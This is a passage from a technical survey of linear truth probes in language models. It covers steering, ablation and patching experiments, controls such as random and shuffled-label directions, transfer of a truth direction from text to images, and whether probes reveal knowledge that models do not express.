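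Thube then copied activations from runs in which LLaVA correctly rejected a false statement into runs in which it accepted one. This corrected the answer in about 23% of attempts, mostly through a few attention heads. The copied activations came from runs that ended in "FALSE", so they may have carried that answer rather than better information about the picture. The swapped-picture experiment on Gemma avoids much of this problem because it balances the answers and changes only the visual evidence. Thube locates the effect in "cross-attention" layers, but LLaVA-1.5 has no separate layers for this and processes image and text tokens in the same attention layers.

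Newer models that reason before answering have a similar weakness. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) inserted one false statement about the image at the start of the reasoning of ten open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. It counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without help and after a true statement. On photographs, the models averaged 94% correct after a neutral sentence but recovered from the false statement only 50% of the time. When a written passage containing the same fact replaced the photograph, they recovered 86% of the time.

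The gap was smaller for charts (69% from the image, 79% from text) and for mathematics problems shown as images (78% and 87%). Gemma 4 26B did best on photographs, with 85% from the image and 99% from text. Uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain the failures, because average recovery was only 47.5% on photographs where the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.99.

These results measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the activations marked the inserted statement as false. A model may fail to compare the statement with the picture, or it may make the comparison and not act on it. A probe at the end of the inserted statement could distinguish these cases. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026), probes for textual evidence favoured the intended answer in 92% to 96% of cases, compared with 69% to 91% for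 visual evidence. This suggests that visual evidence may be harder for probes to read, although the visual labels were also less reliable.

### The experiment missing for Gemma 3 4B

There appears to be no published experiment that fits a truth direction on text in Gemma 3 4B and applies it, unchanged, to claims about pictures. It would need four steps:

1. Fit a difference of means on ordinary text statements, half of them with "not", reading each at its full stop. Choose the layer and the sign using text alone.
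2. Apply the direction to captions that follow a written description, such as "The photo shows a cat."
3. Apply it to the same captions after real pictures, using the two-by-two design with negated captions added.
4. Fit a second probe on the picture-caption pairs, holding out whole object classes, to measure how well any linear probe can do. Then test that probe on the text statements.

The second step matters because a text direction could fail on pictures for two reasons. One is the switch from words to images. The other is that the model can judge "Paris is in France" from stored facts, but has to check a caption against something in the prompt. A direction for stored facts might not carry over to this second kind of truth even when everything is in words. Linear probes can detect conflicts with a text in the prompt, at least in Gemma 2 9B, a larger related model. In *A Single Direction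 of Truth* (2025), a probe on that model reached an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.98 on news summaries, but only 0.70 on synthetic contradictions.

The prompt should not call for a true-or-false answer, because a direction that encodes the model's upcoming answer could then transfer from text to pictures without any shared representation of truth. The pairs should also be limited to those that Gemma classifies correctly in a separate prompt.

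| AUC of the text direction on pictures | AUC of the probe fitted on pictures | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High, with and without "not" | High | Text and pictures share a truth direction |
| High without "not", low with it | High | The text direction detects matching, not truth |
| Near 0.5, but high on written descriptions | High | Truth relative to a picture has its own direction |
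| Near 0.5 on pictures and descriptions | High | The text direction covers stored facts only |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A linear probe can't read the comparison at the full stop |

The first row would be convincing if the text direction worked nearly as well on pictures as the probe fitted on them, and better than random directions, and if the picture probe also worked on text. Fitting one probe on text and pictures together would not be enough, because that probe could be the sum of two separate directions.

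A final set of pictures should show things that contradict what is usually true, such as a blue banana. "The banana is blue" is then true of the picture, while "The banana is yellow" matches the model's stored knowledge. If the yellow sentence scores higher along the text direction, the direction is tracking that stored knowledge instead of what the picture shows.

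## Whether the model uses the direction

A good probe can use a model's activations to classify a statement as true or false, but the model's later layers may not use that information. Most experiments that test this by changing the activations have used models other than Gemma 3 4B. Lee made no interventions in the first version of the Gemma study. The revised version, *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), describes its observations as correlational.

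### Why a readable property may go unused

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both higher for true statements than for false ones, but only the second affects whether the model answers "TRUE" or "FALSE". A probe on the first coordinate could classify every statement correctly, yet changing that coordinate would never change the model's answer.

The same can happen with any number of coordinates. Let $f(h)$ be the model's score for "TRUE" minus its score for "FALSE", as a function of one activation $h$. For a small step $\alpha$ along a direction $v$,

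$$f(h + \alpha v) \approx f(h) + \alpha\, g \cdot v$$

where the gradient $g$ lists how strongly $f$ responds to each coordinate. Fitting a probe uses the activations and the labels but not $g$, so nothing in the fit ensures that $g \cdot v$ is large. A direction can also have a large $g \cdot v$ without carrying any information about truth. At the last layer, for example, some direction raises the score of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE" after any prompt at all.

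Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, approximated each MLP in Gemma 2 2B with sparse features. They traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's most probable next token, then removed the features that belonged to only one of these sets or to both.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
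|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe's score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Much of the toxicity score came from features that had no effect on the next token. The truth probe in this model, by contrast, relies heavily on features that also affect the output. Removing these shared features almost eliminated the truth score and changed the next token in two thirds of cases. However, these features may do something more basic than represent truth, such as identify which city a sentence is about. A lower average score also does not necessarily mean a lower AUC.

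### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v$$

If $v$ is a truth direction that the model uses, a positive $\alpha$ should make it treat a false statement more like a true one, and a negative $\alpha$ should do the reverse. The distance between the average true and false activations along $v$ gives a natural scale for $\alpha$. If they are 10 apart, $\alpha = 10$ moves an average false statement to where an average true one lies. With $\alpha = 500$, the activation ends up far from anything a real sentence produces, so the model's behaviour there is weak evidence about its normal processing.

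Ablation removes the component along a direction. For a $v$ of length one,

$$h \;\to\; h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 5)$, the projection $h \cdot v$ is 7. Ablation gives $(5, 5) - 7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection onto $v$ is zero. If the model needs the removed component to judge statements, ablation should make its judgements worse.

Ablation sets the projection onto $v$ to zero, which may be an unusual value. If every sentence projects to about 7, ablation also subtracts a large constant, and the damage may have nothing to do with truth. Gemma 3 4B's massive activations pose the same problem, since the model still works when they are set to their averages but not when they are set to zero. Subtracting $((h - \mu) \cdot v)\, v$, where $\mu$ is the average activation, is safer because it gives every sentence the average projection. A null result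 is also hard to interpret. The model may have a second copy of the information along another direction, or a later layer may write it back, so many researchers ablate at every layer.

Patching copies an activation from one input into a run on another, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment with Chicago and Toronto. Because it replaces the whole activation, it can show that a position and layer matter but not which direction matters. A narrower version copies only the component along $v$ from the other input's activation $h'$:

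$$h \;\to\; h + \left((h' - h) \cdot v\right) v$$

If a false statement projects to 3 and its true partner to 7, the intervention adds $4v$. The size of the change always comes from a real sentence, so there is no need to choose $\alpha$.

### Controls

Adding almost any large vector will change some answers, so the first control is to add a random vector of the same length as the truth vector in the same place. This is a weak control because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that affects later layers. A stricter control is a difference of means computed from shuffled labels and scaled to the same length, because it lies among the directions in which real activations vary.

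The researcher should also report the effect at a range of strengths $\alpha$. An effect that grows steadily with $\alpha$ and reverses when $\alpha$ changes sign is more convincing than one that appears only at a single large value.

Unrelated behaviour should stay the same. A common measure is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before the intervention, $p$, and after it, $q$:

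$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero if nothing has changed. Shifting a choice between two tokens from 50:50 to 64:36 gives about 0.04.

Reversing the question can distinguish a truth direction from one that merely makes the model agree, which none of these controls can do. The table shows how each direction should affect the answer about a false statement such as "Paris is in Japan".

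| Direction added | "Is this statement true?" | "Is this statement false?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| Truth | Yes | No |
| Saying "yes" | Yes | Yes |

### Making a model call false statements true

The best-known interventions on a truth direction are those of Marks and Tegmark on LLaMA-2. Their prompt contained two labelled translation statements, then an unlabelled one followed by "This statement is:". They added a direction at the end of the unlabelled statement, in the layers that patching had picked out, and recorded $D$, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect on false statements is

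$$\frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treats false statements as it treats true ones. If $D$ averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the average for false ones to 0.48, the effect is 1.08/1.4, or 0.77. The effect of subtracting the direction from true statements is calculated the same way.

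| Statements used to fit the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
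| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

These effects are large, and they carry over from statements about cities and numbers to statements about translations. On the true and false statements, the difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, but nearly all of its advantage is in the smaller model. Averaged over the eight comparisons for each model, its effect was 0.72 in the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.24 for the other method. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79.

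Part of the advantage may come from the length of the step. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raises the average false statement's score on that probe to the average true statement's score. For the difference of means, this step is the full vector $\theta$ between the two averages. For a logistic direction at an angle $\varphi$ to $\theta$, the step is only $\cos\varphi$ times as long. In the earlier example with truth and geography, $\theta$ is (4, 0) and the widest-margin direction is (1, −1). The scaled step along the widest-margin direction is (2, −2), which moves the activation only half as far along the truth coordinate as $\theta$ does. Comparing steps of equal length would show how much of the advantage remains.

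The number comparisons show most clearly that a more accurate probe can have a weaker causal effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on translations, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the false-to-true effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it.

### Several directions that change an answer

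*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether more than one direction can change a model's judgement. The researchers used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. They asked each model whether a simple factual statement about cities, chemical elements or animals was accurate, and allowed only the answers "Yes" and "No".

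The researchers used gradient-based optimisation, rather than averages, to find up to five perpendicular directions. They optimised each direction to produce "Yes" when added to a false statement, produce "No" when ablated from a true one, and leave replies to ordinary instructions unchanged. All the combinations of these directions with non-negative weights form a cone. They drew 64 random combinations from each cone and measured how often the intervention switched a correct answer.

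| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

One direction was enough in every model, including the two small ones, but larger cones worked reliably only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. General damage to the model doesn't explain the switches, because ablation changed the output on 200 unrelated instructions by an average KL divergence of only 0.026 to 0.045 in the four models reported.

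Interventions along several perpendicular directions can change the output even if it depends on only one direction, so the experiment doesn't establish Yu and colleagues' conclusion that truth occupies several dimensions. Suppose the output depends only on the direction $g = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$. Each of the five coordinate axes then has $g \cdot v = 1$, so a large enough step along any of them raises the score for "Yes". Ablating an axis can act like a step along it if the activations have a large constant component in that direction, because removing that component moves every activation by about the same amount.

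The cosines aren't evidence of extra structure either. In Gemma 2 9B, one direction in each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and the others had cosines around $10^{-9}$. Random directions in that model typically have cosines of about ±0.017, so the search procedure almost certainly made the other directions in each cone perpendicular to the difference of means.

The larger problem is that the search optimised for a change of answer, so a direction for "yes" and "no" would satisfy it as well as a direction for truth. The unrelated instructions did little to rule this out, because most were not yes-no questions. When the models could answer freely, they sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention. This suggests that the directions affect something more general than one English word, but it could still be agreement rather than truth. Asking whether a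 statement is false would distinguish the two, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "no".

### Steering summaries in Gemma 2

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill and colleagues) steered a model while it wrote free text instead of making a forced choice. The direction separates sentences that a source document supports from sentences it does not, so it concerns faithfulness to a text rather than truth about the world. O'Neill and colleagues took a logistic probe from layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, scaled it to length one, and added it at the start of generation with strengths from −60 to +60. At each strength the model wrote 128 news summaries, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each contained an unsupported claim.

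| Strength | Summaries with unsupported claims | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | Below 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but it is less clear that the direction controls whether its summaries stay faithful to the source. At −60 most summaries repeated themselves, and repetitive text makes few new claims that could be wrong. When the researchers ran a similar probe from Gemma 2 9B on a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages were also full of repeated phrases. The direction may therefore run from repetition to novelty, with unsupported claims as one consequence of novelty. Comparing only summaries with equally little repetition would test this.

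### Removing what the MLPs write against truth

Vicidomini intervened to find out why truth becomes harder to read in later layers. After the layer where the truth axis works best, the MLPs tend to add a component that points towards "false" for true statements and vice versa. This could weaken the signal, or be a side effect of the truth axis changing direction between layers.

He removed the part of each MLP's output parallel to the axis and measured the AUC further downstream along the original axis. The AUC rose in 17 of 18 interventions across six models, including Gemma 2 2B. Removing a random direction in the same way changed the AUC by no more than 0.001. The result is hard to attribute to chance, although interventions in the same model are not independent tests.

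The average gain was 0.014, so this component accounts for little of the decline. In a cruder test on nine models, switching off the MLPs entirely for three layers raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.21, with the axis refitted each time. Some of the MLPs' output is also useful to later layers. At the layer just after the peak, removing the perpendicular part instead lowered the downstream AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 in three models.

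All these figures show which parts of the model strengthen or weaken the truth signal that a probe reads. They don't measure the model's output, and a model with a slightly more readable truth signal might still give exactly the same answers.

### Do probes find knowledge the model does not express?

If a model's activations contain information about truth that the model doesn't use in its answers, a probe could be right where the model is wrong. Researchers often support this idea by showing that a probe is more accurate than the model's answers, but the comparison depends on how they measure the answers.

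Armstrong and colleagues first reported a large gap. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, they used their school-science direction to choose among the answers to new science questions.

| Model | Choosing by average word probability | Choosing by the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.4% | 66.5% |

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (October 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Outside TruthfulQA, reading the hidden states (activations) gave worse results than the model's output in all 36 comparisons across 12 models.

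The choice of baseline can easily produce a difference this large. Scoring by average word probability rates each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and it penalises correct answers with unusual wording. Models usually do much better when they see all the options and pick one. The TruthfulQA exception is also weak evidence of hidden knowledge, since a direction fitted on TruthfulQA questions could pick up the wording cues that Namjoo and colleagues found.

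In the first paper, the researchers had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions and used the direction to choose among them. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, slightly below the 36.0% accuracy of the model's default answers, even though at least one of the five was right for 46.7% of the questions. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this result to the difference in format between the long free answers and the short ones used to fit the direction.

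Two other recent studies measured what activations add to simpler information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. A classifier using activations was 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall than the best classifier using only features of the prompt, such as its topic and rough difficulty, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions. Both differences are within the variation between folds. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found small but consistent gains over information from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were at most 0.004, partly because the AUC from the output alone was already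 close to the maximum.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also gives a reason to expect the model to make little use of the direction. The model's computation determines whether it refuses a question or makes up an answer, so its activations must encode that choice. But an answer's correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it at all.

The best evidence on the other side is in *Revealing economic facts* (2025). A linear model fitted on activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. But the labels may have supplied part of the knowledge. If the activations for a district encode that it is rural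 and remote, the linear model can learn from a few dozen examples how those features relate to income, even if the language model has no figure for that district. The paper partly answers this objection by testing a statistic with no labels. Estimates made by transferring what was learned from other statistics were also more accurate than the written answers.

Every truth probe should therefore have to beat the baseline of asking the model whether a statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that common probes sometimes do worse than this baseline. The comparison is fair only if both methods can use the same information, for instance if the probe's labelled examples are also used to set the threshold between "true" and "false" for the model's answers. If a probe still does better, it could be detecting knowledge that the model's answers don't reveal, or using a cue in the test set.

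### Truth, belief or agreement with a label

A probe's score most directly measures agreement with the labels in its training data. This description applies whether the probe tracks wording or truth. Calling the score a measure of belief is a much stronger claim, because it assumes something about the model's inner workings.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. The tests in the last column are examples of how to apply these conditions to a small model.

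| Standard | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs | Score held-out facts that the model can complete |
| Coherence | Its values for related statements fit together | Check that a statement and its negation get probabilities adding up to one |
| Uniformity | It has the same form across different subjects | Hold out an entire kind of claim |
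| Use | It guides what the model does | Steer it and observe the model's answers and inferences |

No single standard is enough. Even a representation of what a medieval physician would say could be perfectly coherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a model to pass the coherence tests that probing methods now use. They ask for uniformity because accuracy on labelled facts doesn't guarantee accuracy on new subjects. They treat uniformity and coherence as matters of degree and expect real models to satisfy each partially. They acknowledge that on many philosophical accounts, having a belief consists in behaving in certain ways and so requires no internal representation.

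The use standard requires more than a changed answer. Believing that Maria has moved to Rome should affect whether a model accepts that she lives in Italy. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests this by moving the activation of a premise along a truth direction and measuring whether a related statement later in the text also moves along that direction. The results suggest that such directions help carry information from the premise to the conclusion, which is closer to how a belief works than a switch from "No" to "Yes". However, irrelevant context often shifted the scores as well.

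In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking the truth can help a system achieve other goals. They are answering the common objection that a language model can't have beliefs because its training only rewards predicting text. A model that represents where Paris is, for example, will predict many sentences about Paris better.

A different objection to calling the score "truth" draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* applies the idea to probes with the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is false if the probe labels it true and true if the probe labels it false, so the probe is wrong however well it was built.

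Replacing the two labels with degrees of truth from 0 to 1 helps only with the simplest cases. "This sentence is not true" gets a value $x$ with $x = 1 - x$, so $x = 0.5$ is consistent. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent value. If its score is below 0.5, it is true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or higher, it is false and should score 0.

Jansma tried such sentences on a simple probe for Qwen3.5-4B, a model about the size of Gemma 3 4B, and the scores were erratic. The probe handled "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone was not the cause.

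The argument is sound, but it isn't specific to directions or language models. It applies equally to a neural network, a panel of experts or a person who has to answer "Will your answer to this question be no?" It rules out a probe that is right about every English sentence, including sentences about the probe itself, but it allows one with a narrower scope. Tarski also defined truth precisely for formal languages by working in a richer language outside them. A researcher who labels sentences about cities is in a similar position, because those sentences never mention the probe.

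Jansma accepts that probes can be useful without defining truth, and expects them to help researchers understand models and notice misaligned behaviour early. The Qwen probe, fitted on 120 sentences, classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly. Its only mistakes were in arithmetic.
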